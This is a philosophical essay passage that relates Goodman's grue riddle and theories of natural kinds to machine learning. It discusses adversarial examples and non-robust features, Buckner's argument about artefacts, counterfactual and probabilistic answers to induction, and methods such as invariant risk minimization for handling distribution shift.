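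Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, starts from the categories that scientists use. The members of a biological species share most of a cluster of properties, but they need not share any single defining property. Mechanisms such as interbreeding keep the cluster together, and Boyd calls this a **homeostatic property cluster**. Some populations fall between two species, and Boyd argues that a sharper definition of species would only hide how evolution works.

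Boyd's account of induction starts from a problem raised by John Locke. If every sample of a substance has behaved in a certain way because of its microstructure, we can expect the same of the next sample only if we have reason to think its microstructure is similar. Our categories therefore have to fit the causal structure of the world, and we find out by research whether they do. People can define "fish fork" however they like, but not "gene". In emeralds, traces of chromium or vanadium produce the colour, and no known mechanism connects a stone's colour with the date it was first examined. This is a good reason to expect emeralds examined after *t* to be green, though all our evidence about chromium also comes from before *t*.

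Ian Hacking thought the theory too generous, arguing that people, not nature, decide which family resemblances make a kind. Boyd replied that in many kinds, causes hold the properties together, whatever people decide. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, reports the opposite complaint, that the theory is too strict. Electrons and chemical elements are among the best examples of natural kinds, yet they do not seem to need any mechanism to hold their properties together.

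Valero drops every condition except projectibility, so a kind is natural to the degree that we can infer other things from membership in it. If we know that an animal is a tiger, we can infer a lot about its diet, anatomy and ancestry, but we can infer almost nothing about something from its having been discovered on a Tuesday. Jade is in between, because it is two different minerals but both are hard and suitable for making tools. Other philosophers have used jade to argue that projectibility is not enough to make a kind natural, but Valero can say that jade is a less natural kind than tigers.

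This is a sensible theory of kinds, but it can't solve Goodman's riddle. If "natural" just means "highly projectible", calling "green" natural doesn't explain why it is projectible. But the theory does give us a test, which is how many *different* things a predicate helps to predict. The same test separated "grass" from the compound of animal and pixel.

### Adversarial examples

People can recognize categories such as tigers and jade, but neural networks may detect predictive categories that people can't. In a well-known demonstration from 2014, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for anyone to notice, and a network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such an input is called an **adversarial example**. An attacker makes one by calculating how the network's answer depends on each pixel, then changing every pixel slightly to favour a wrong answer,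 usually in several steps. Most researchers regarded these errors as a malfunction that had little to do with pandas or gibbons.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature *f* be any function that gives each image *x* a number, shifted so that its average is zero. The feature is **useful** if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is **robust** if that average stays above zero when an attacker changes each image slightly, in the most damaging way allowed. A useful feature that fails this second test is **non-robust**. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

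Ilyas and colleagues first tried to separate the two types of feature in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They started with a network that had been through adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels. For each training photo, they took another photo at random and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the original. They then gave it the original's label. Features that this network ignored still came from the random photo, so they no longer predicted the label. This produced a "robust" dataset, and the same procedure with an ordinary network produced a "non-robust" one. They trained new networks on both:

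| Training data and method | Accuracy, unaltered photos | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original photos, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinary network much harder to fool, so the weakness can't lie entirely in the training method.

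In the second experiment, the researchers altered each photo slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, then relabelled it with the wrong class. They chose that class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, which turned every cat into a "deer" and every dog into a "frog". To a person, these are just mislabelled photos. But when new networks trained on them were tested on unaltered photos with correct labels, they scored 63.3 per cent with random classes and 43.7 per cent with the fixed rule, where guessing would give 10. On a set of animal photos from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9 and 64.4 per cent.

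The fixed rule is the harder test. A network that learned what each class looks like from those photos would call every cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The new networks must have learned patterns in the tiny alterations that also predict the class of ordinary photos. This would explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both would have learned similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon" and look like mistakes only because people do not use these patterns. The visible and invisible patterns occur together in ordinary photos. An attack separates them, which shows that the network had partly been projecting the invisible ones.

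### What the replies changed

The journal *Distill* published several replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks that fooled one network while ten others still answered correctly. These attacks fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network scored 2.5 per cent on the correct labels. So some adversarial examples contain no useful features for a network to learn. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed and said they had never meant to deny this, only to claim that fixing such bugs would not be enough.

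Nakkiran also called their definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on images that never occur. This is Goodman's construction, and it is a problem for the definition more than for the experiments. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, made a related point by mixing a useful robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. The mixture still counts as useful and non-robust. But such mixtures could not have produced the fixed-rule result, because an attack would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label.

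The random-label result is less secure. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations had also added faint traces of robust features to the images. A simple model that used only robust features scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random labels. It scored 6.8 per cent with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing, so leakage can't explain the fixed-rule result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations were unnecessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photos it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered photos scored 49.7 per cent on the correct labels. Wallace's explanation is that a network's mistakes carry information about what it has learned. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse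 on grass a frog, and a second network can pick up the association from that error. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network could learn something useful in this way only if the first had already done so. That seems right, but the useful patterns could be ones people can easily see, such as a green background, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that they are invisible.

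More recent work has not settled what the patterns are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, say that no explanation is widely accepted yet, and propose their own, based on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. An attacker can then weakly activate many unrelated features whose effects add up to "gibbon". In toy networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence from a real image classifier was indirect, because nobody can yet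 control the overlap in one.

If they are right, the alteration that makes a model label a panda a "gibbon" need not resemble anything about gibbons. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, and treats both as real. It is therefore fairly well established that useful non-robust features exist, but not how much of the adversarial example problem they explain.

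### Buckner's argument

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects these results to Quine. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks use features that people do not recognize but that predict the labels of new, unaltered images.
2. People do not find things that share such a feature similar, so the feature is not natural in Quine's sense.
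3. Quine gave a practical reason to trust our inborn sense of similarity. This reason does not show that other features are not projectible.
4. So science might make progress by starting from the features that networks detect.
5. But a feature can be predictive and still be an **artefact**, a product of the method of investigation and not of the thing under study.
6. Nobody has a theory of which features in deep learning are artefacts.
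7. So we can't yet say whether science should rely on them.

The fixed-rule experiment supports the first premise, but the second is less certain. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed, well above chance, how a network would label images that looked like nonsense. Calling a feature "non-robust" also means only that a small change can reverse it, not that people cannot see it. The third premise is correct and fits Quine's expectation that science would stop relying on our sense of similarity.

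The fifth premise is the most important because it contradicts the assumption that a pattern must be either noise or a real feature. Lens flare in a photograph is neither, since it helps locate the light source but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine. The migraine's shimmering pattern predicted perfectly that Buckner was cycling through that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest. On the other hand, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that we can't, and our inability to see those contrasts doesn't make them artefacts.

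Buckner suggests three ways to tell artifacts from real features. Researchers could classify the features and trace which design choices produce them, as engineers did with the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images. They could check whether different methods find the same feature. They could also test whether changing the feature changes anything else. For example, a migraine drug removes the shimmering a person sees over a forest but doesn't change the forest.

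Later results on the second test are mixed. Non-robust features carry over between networks of different designs, which suggests that they are not artefacts of one design. But Li and colleagues found that they carry over poorly to other ways of learning. Agreement between methods can also mislead when they all use the same photographs, since a quirk of the camera would show up every time. Buckner admits that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of lens flares into a *Star Trek* film.

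### Does predictive success show projectibility?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness as an average over one distribution. Like a high score on any held-out test, a high score for a non-robust feature supports projecting that feature to more images from the same source, but not to images from other sources.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested what happens after a shift, using five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features beat chance on all five. On tissue slides, for example, they scored 59 per cent, where guessing would give 11. (The researchers used random target labels, so leaked robust features may account for some of this.) They then compared networks trained in the ordinary way with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features, on both clean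 and corrupted images:

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Ordinary training, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

In four of the five datasets, using the non-robust features helped on clean images and hurt on corrupted ones. The exception was the dataset of chest X-rays for pneumonia.

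Poor results on the corrupted images don't show that these features are unprojectible, because the corruptions included blurring, added noise and image compression, which can wipe out fine detail. Someone who sorts emeralds by colour will also do badly in the dark, and that doesn't make "green" unprojectible. A better test would use sharp images from a different hospital, to see whether the same fine detail still goes with the same diagnosis. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test natural shifts of this kind.

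Fine detail can also mislead a network on ordinary photos. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photos. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0 per cent of them, and the adversarially trained one alone on 4.3 per cent. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of this second group, the ordinary network got 31.8 per cent of them right, but its score could only rise because it had got every photo in the group wrong. In a more informative experiment, they transplanted the fine detail from these photos onto photos that both networks classified correctly, and the wrong label carried over in only 0.17 per cent of cases. The misleading detail seems to have no fixed meaning and to work only in combination with a particular image.

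### Prediction without explanation

A feature can be projectible without explaining what it predicts. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, but it does not cause the storm, and fixing the needle in place would not prevent it. Buckner's migraine example is similar. If the forest and the cyclist stay the same, we can reasonably project the link between the shimmering and the forest to the next sunny day, but the link does not explain why the forest is there.

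These features are useless for explanation because they do not cause what they predict, not because they are hard to understand. A barometer reading, for example, is easy to understand and predicts the weather without causing it. A feature that nobody can grasp might still explain something. Buckner's example is protein folding, where networks may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids. If chemists could alter such a pattern and reliably get the fold they wanted, it would be hard to dismiss the pattern as an artefact. Some philosophers hold that an explanation has to give people a feeling of understanding. Buckner replies that this feeling is only one of the things we want from explanations, along with accuracy, precision and a good fit with other theories, and that a feature could provide the others without it.

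Valero's measure suggests another test, which people can run without understanding the feature. The pattern that goes with "deer" in a set of photos might also help predict the animal's age, its diet or the species it lives among. If so, the pattern would be a natural kind to some degree, even though people can't see it. If it predicts only the label, and only in photos from one source, it is closer to a property like "discovered on a Tuesday".

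## Background knowledge and further evidence as the licence to project

Chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of an element and publish the result as true of all samples. They rely on what they know about elements, without first checking whether "melts at 271 degrees" is a simple or entrenched predicate. Some philosophers conclude that no general test separates "green" from "grue", and that particular facts about a subject determine which regularities people may extend to new cases. In a 1980 paper, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter called it a mistake even to start by sorting predicates into projectible and non-projectible ones.

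### If nobody had looked

Jackson had proposed an alternative in 1975. Suppose every lobster a diner has seen was red. The diner should not expect lobsters in the sea to be red, because a cook boiled all the ones the diner saw, and they would not have been red otherwise. The inference fails even though "red" is a good predicate, and seeing more boiled lobsters would not justify it.

Jackson's **counterfactual condition** generalizes this. Suppose every observed *F* was both *H* and *G*. These observations do not support the claim that *F*s which are not *H* are also *G* if we know that the observed *F*s would not have been *G* if they had not been *H*. In the lobster example, *F* is "lobster", *H* is "boiled" and *G* is "red".

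For emeralds, *H* is "examined before *t*". A green emerald examined before *t* would still have been green if nobody had examined it, so "green" meets the condition. But it would not have been grue, because a green emerald that nobody examines before *t* is not grue, so "grue" fails the condition.

A grue-speaker could assert the opposite, that the stone would have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that this grue-speaker disagrees with us about emeralds, whereas everyone agrees that both dictionaries are correct when the definitions of "green" and "grue" are exchanged. Physics and chemistry give us good reasons to think that looking at a stone does not determine its colour. The grue-speaker might instead claim to accept all our physics but judge differently which imaginary situations resemble the real one. Warren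 answers that such a person no longer means what we mean by "would have been".

Warren is right that the dispute is now about facts, but we learned those facts by induction too, and nobody has ever observed the colour of an unexamined emerald. Warren accepts that our knowledge of the counterfactuals needs its own explanation, and explains it by the success of our overall scientific picture of the world.

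Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, argues that it matters which counterfactual we know to be true because any evidence about an object includes such a counterfactual. Someone who accepts "this emerald is green" as a fact about the stone also accepts that it would be green if unobserved. Accepting "this emerald is grue" in the same sense means accepting that it would be blue if unobserved. Nobody can consistently accept both, so one set of observations cannot confirm both hypotheses. This blocks Goodman's conclusion that the same emeralds confirm any prediction, but it does not determine which of the two kinds of evidence we have.

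### Confounded samples

Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Goodman's Problem and Scientific Methodology* (2003), connected Jackson's idea to ordinary statistical practice. Researchers worry that their way of collecting data may have produced the result. If a clinic offers a new drug only to its healthier patients, their recovery is weak evidence about the drug, because health is a confounding variable. For "grue", the confounding variable is having been examined.

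On this approach, an inference from observed *F*s to the conclusion that all *F*s are *G* fails if the observed ones are *G* because of some property that other *F*s lack. That may be too strict. Crows are black because their feathers are rich in melanin, and albino crows lack it. Someone who has seen only black crows and has never heard of albinos can still reasonably conclude that all crows are black, even though that is false. A sensible rule should forbid ignoring a confounder that one has reason to suspect, but it should not require that there are no confounders.

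Neth's *Random Emeralds* uses probability instead of counterfactuals. Suppose someone will examine ten emeralds in random order, and a stone's colour gives no information about its place in that order. Then any two orders of the same colours are equally probable. If "grue" switches from green to blue after the fifth stone, "all grue" requires five green stones followed by five blue ones. Five green and five blue stones can come in 252 orders, so the probability of "all grue" before anyone looks is at most 1 in 252. With fifty emeralds and the same switch, it is less than 1 in two million. "All green" has no such limit, because if every stone is green, only one order of colours is possible.

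A grue-speaker could try to reverse the argument by treating all orders of "grue" and "bleen" as equally probable. With two emeralds and the switch after the first, "grue, then bleen" means that both are green and "bleen, then grue" means that both are blue, so the grue-speaker has to think these equally probable. But examining stones in random order is compatible with any opinion about their colour, including a 60 per cent probability that both are blue, so random sampling does not justify the assumption that the reversed argument needs. Neth concedes that a grue-speaker can still deny that colour is independent of the order of examination, but this would be a belief about the world rather than a choice of vocabulary.

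This is one of the better answers to Goodman, and it helps explain why held-out tests work. When developers shuffle their photos before setting some aside, a rule could change exactly where the training set ends only by an enormous coincidence. The argument no longer applies after a distribution shift. If all the photos with red pixels came first and all the ones with yellow pixels came later, the order was not random, and there is a real difference between the two groups.

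### No model, no inference

Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, works out what someone has to assume before green emeralds can favour "green" at all. Sober separates generalizations about all emeralds from predictions about the next one, and the probability of a hypothesis from how much the evidence raises it. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the emeralds in the sample will all be green, and *q* the probability that the next one will be. Let *c* be the probability that both happen, minus *pq*. If *c* is above zero, past and future colours are positively correlated. Assuming that the next emerald is either green or blue, the results are:

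| Comparison | What "green" needs in order to come out ahead |
|---|---|
| How far the sample raises "all green" and "all grue" | "All green" was more probable to begin with |
| How probable "all green" and "all grue" are afterwards | "All green" was more probable to begin with |
| How far the sample raises "next one green" and "next one grue" | *c* > 0 |
| How probable "next one green" and "next one grue" are afterwards | *c* > *p*(1 − 2*q*)/2 |

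The first two rows follow from Bayes' theorem. Both generalizations imply that the sample will be green, so finding it green multiplies the probability of each by 1/*p*. In the last row, the probability that the next emerald is green rises from *q* to *q* + *c*/*p*, which must exceed one half. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, *c* must exceed 0.04, so a weak correlation would not be enough.

Evidence can support a generalization without supporting the next prediction. Suppose someone fills an urn with a thousand balls, tossing a coin each time to choose red or green. We then draw 250 balls, keep them out, and find them all green. The claim that all thousand are green is now far more probable than it was, because a quarter of the ways it could have been false are gone. But the next ball still has a 50 per cent chance of being red. (Sober's version puts each ball back, which slightly spoils the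 example. The next draw may then repeat a ball already seen, so its chance of being green rises to about 60 per cent.)

Goodman held that only lawlike generalizations gain support from their instances. Suppose we draw some green balls from an urn in which nothing connects the balls' colours. If all the balls in the urn were green, it would be luck, as it would be if every man in a room were a third son. The sample still makes it more probable that all the balls are green, because it rules out exceptions among those drawn. Goodman could answer that this is not real support, since the sample gives no reason to expect anything about the balls still in the urn. If emeralds are different, it is because we think something connects their colours, such as a shared structure.

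Sober concludes that simplicity and entrenchment are the wrong kind of criteria. A simpler hypothesis may be more probable, but only because of facts about the subject, and simplicity adds nothing once we state those facts. Entrenchment is a fact about past human behaviour, and no description of the past alone can favour one prediction over another. Sober thinks no solution can rest only on past experience and pure reason, and compares asking for one to asking which types of butter can cut a diamond.

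### Bismuth and wax

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) extends this to all inductive reasoning. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can securely infer that all samples do. But the same inference about wax, from some samples melting at 91°C, is weak. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even the rule about elements has exceptions, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

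Norton calls such a licensing fact a **material postulate** and holds that every good induction depends on one, even if the person making it is unaware of it. His slogan is that "all induction is local". A universal rule such as "generalize only about uniform groups" is empty unless it specifies how the groups must be uniform, and once it does, it holds only in some domains. Bertrand Russell's principles of induction, for example, ruled out action at a distance, so they would make induction impossible in any universe that had it.

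Goodman attributed our confidence in generalizing about a new element to the entrenchment of the parent predicate "chemical element". Norton keeps the inference but bases it on a fact about elements rather than on chemists' habits. This is an improvement because people also had habits about wax, so habit alone doesn't explain why such inferences are more reliable for elements.

The obvious objection to Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. We learned by induction from many experiments that samples of an element are alike. That induction needed a licensing fact of its own, which we must also have learned by induction, and so on. Either the chain never ends, or it ends in a few bare observations that license almost nothing. Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, answers that the objection wrongly assumes a hierarchy in which each general fact can be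 supported only by less general ones. In a mature science, facts support one another in many directions. For instance, atomic theory supports the uniformity of elements, and melting points are part of the evidence for atomic theory.

Norton's account fairly describes how scientists defend particular claims, but it does not eliminate grue. We can replace every law in the network with a version that changes at *t*, and the new laws will fit every observation made so far and support one another just as well. Norton can reply that the altered laws license no inductions because they are false. If so, whether an induction is good depends on facts that the person making it may have no independent way to check.

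### Leaves and paint

If particular facts license inductions, a grue-like predicate will sometimes be the right one to project. Briggs (2015), in *The Problem of Grue Isn't*, points out that grue-like reasoning works for autumn leaves, provided that we get the date right. To match Goodman's definition, call a maple leaf "gred" if someone examines it before mid-October and it is green, or nobody does and it is red. A botanist who has examined a thousand leaves in July has found them all green and all gred. The botanist should project "gred" to leaves on the same trees that nobody will examine until late October, because the botanist knows from evidence other than the thousand leaves that chlorophyll breaks down in autumn.

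Schramm tells a story about a factory that accidentally makes green paint that will turn blue after ten years, and sells it as "guaranteed grue", in the colour-changing sense of "grue". A neighbour paints a fence with a tin bought on the black market, but Schramm suspects that the tin contains ordinary green paint. They see the same green fence, understand the same words and apply the same logic, but they expect different colours in 2020. Looking at the fence more often before then would not settle the disagreement, but a chemical analysis of the paint might.

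A rule against bent predicates would rule out the botanist's correct prediction about October. But Briggs goes too far in concluding that grue was never a problem. Briggs says we expect emeralds to stay green because we expect whatever causes their colour to stay the same, but that second expectation is also a projection.

### Putting knowledge into the data

People who train models also supply background knowledge, often before training starts. In *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology*, Li (2023) finds the problems behind the Rashomon effect, underspecification and the no-free-lunch theorem in Goodman's riddle. Li proposes improving the **data ontology**, the categories people use to turn information into data, by choosing categories that fit what they already know about the subject, and gives examples from climate science.

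Suppose a model predicts leaf colour from the date, recorded as the number of days since 1 January 2020. Every date it receives in use will be a larger number than any in its training data. If the developers record the day of the year instead, next October's dates will match last October's, and the model will already have seen the leaves change from green to red on those dates. Using the same photographs, the developers have added the knowledge that seasons repeat, which is what Goodman meant by right categorization. Li's remedy can help in this way, but it does not tell developers which categories are right when nobody knows the subject well.

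Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning does not let scientists do without theory, because theory enters when people formulate the problem, decide what to measure, design the model and choose what counts as success. The opposite belief is common. A report from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, for example, described the standard approach as looking for patterns in a large dataset without considering where the data came from.

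AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the main example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists had noticed that two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. The system therefore receives the chain, an alignment of related chains from other organisms, and the known structures of some similar proteins. The network learned much from data, but biologists' ideas about evolution determined which data it received.

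Andrews is right about AlphaFold, but the general argument proves less than it seems to. It relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a learner needs some inductive bias, but that bias does not have to be a theory of the subject or anything a person knows. The LSTMs that doubled after one long example and added after a shorter one had a strong bias that nobody had chosen. Developers can therefore train a model without stating a theory, but they then have no reason to expect its bias to suit the subject.

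### Several environments

When nobody knows which feature to trust, developers can collect data under several sets of conditions and see which regularities survive. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They call each set of conditions an **environment**. A function Φ extracts features from an input, and a classifier *w* turns the features into an answer. If *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, the method looks for the Φ and *w* that

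minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* minimizing *R*ₑ(*v* ∘ Φ) over all classifiers *v*, in every environment *e*.

The first part is ordinary training. The constraint requires that no other classifier on the same features would perform better in any single environment. Since this is hard to compute, the practical version adds a penalty that grows with how much adjusting *w* could improve performance in each environment.

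Suppose that developers have photos of cows and camels, in equal numbers, from two farms. The animal's outline indicates the right label 75 per cent of the time at both, because many of the photos are blurred. The ground is a better guide, but not equally good at both farms. On the coast, where people will use the model, it is usually misleading:

| Rule | Valley farm | Hill farm | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
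| Label by outline | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Label by ground | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Averaged over the two farms, the ground predicts the animal correctly 85 per cent of the time, so ordinary training favours it. The ground fails the constraint because no single classifier based on it is best on both farms. When an animal stands on grass, the best probability to give "cow" is 90 per cent in the valley and 80 per cent in the hills. A rule that combines ground and outline fails for the same reason. The outline passes, and by using it the developers lose ten points of accuracy on the farms but gain 65 on the coast.

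The original experiment used the same percentages, with the shape of a handwritten digit instead of the outline and its colour instead of the ground. After the colours reversed, an ordinary network scored 17 per cent and one trained with the new method scored 67 per cent.

The method assumes that the useful relation stays the same everywhere and that the misleading one varies between the training environments. If the ground had predicted correctly 85 per cent of the time at both farms, it would have satisfied the constraint and outperformed the outline. It would also have satisfied the constraint if every cow at both farms had stood on grass, which is the case closest to Goodman's.

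In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski studied how much variation across environments is enough. In a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more environments than spurious features. For nonlinear models, they constructed a rival predictor that nearly satisfies the method's invariance constraint. Like "grue", it matches the right rule on typical training inputs but departs from it on inputs far from them, where it relies on the spurious features.

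### A fair comparison

Two of the method's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later tested it against ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared fourteen training methods on seven collections of images, using the same networks and the same amount of tuning for each. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

Results on the coloured digits show part of the reason. Every such method has settings to choose, such as the size of the penalty. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using only data from the training environments, invariant risk minimization averaged 52.0 per cent accuracy and ordinary training 51.5. When they used data from the test environment, the figures were 67.7 and 57.8. Much of the method's advantage therefore depended on information about the new environment, which developers often do not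 have.

These methods may also have had little to gain on the benchmarks, because most of the benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting reliance on spurious features, as Salaudeen and colleagues argued. This weakens the evidence against the idea of invariance, but it does not make the methods more useful on the kinds of shift those benchmarks represent.

### Several answers and a deciding example

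Another approach has a person choose among hypotheses that fit the training data equally well. In one version, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train a network with several output layers, or "heads", all of which must fit the labelled data. They also give it unlabelled data from the new setting and penalize the heads for giving related answers there. The penalty uses **mutual information**, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's and is zero if the answers are independent. A person then labels a few of the new examples on which the heads disagree, and the developers keep the head that gets them right.

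Suppose all the training photos show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the unlabelled photos contain all four combinations of animal and ground equally often. One head can label by the animal and another by the ground. Both fit the training photos, but their answers on the unlabelled photos are independent. Labelling one photo of a cow on sand as "cow" rules out the second head. With more heads, each label for a photo on which the remaining heads disagree rules out at least one of them, so choosing among ten heads takes at most nine labels.

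This approach suits Goodman's problem better than looking for invariance, because it works even when the training data contain no exceptions. But it needs unlabelled data on which the rival rules make different predictions, and one of the heads must have learned the right rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2024) found that such methods are very sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data. The choice of network and pretraining also mattered, and using the second-best choice could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The network's inductive bias still determines which rules the person can choose from.

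The penalty can also miss a grue-like rival. Suppose every unlabelled photo has a yellow pixel. "Cat or dog" and its XOR rival then always give opposite answers. Each answer determines the other, so their mutual information is as high as if they always agreed, and training would penalize that pair. If half the photos had a yellow pixel and half had a red one, the two rules' answers would be independent, and the network could produce both.

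### Rivals that pass every test

More environments and more deciding examples rule out particular rivals, but no finite number rules out all of them. As with "safe" and "saferous", a rival can depend on any condition that has held in every environment and example so far. For example, Φ′ could extract the same features as Φ while that condition holds, and features that lead to the opposite answer once it fails. With any given classifier, Φ′ and Φ have the same loss in every training environment, so Φ′ meets the constraint of invariant risk minimization if and only if Φ does.

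Developers therefore have to decide which conditions are worth varying, and the philosophers' emphasis on particular facts helps them choose. Someone who builds a leaf classifier and knows that leaves lose chlorophyll in autumn will collect photographs in October before checking whether the existing ones cover every day of the week.
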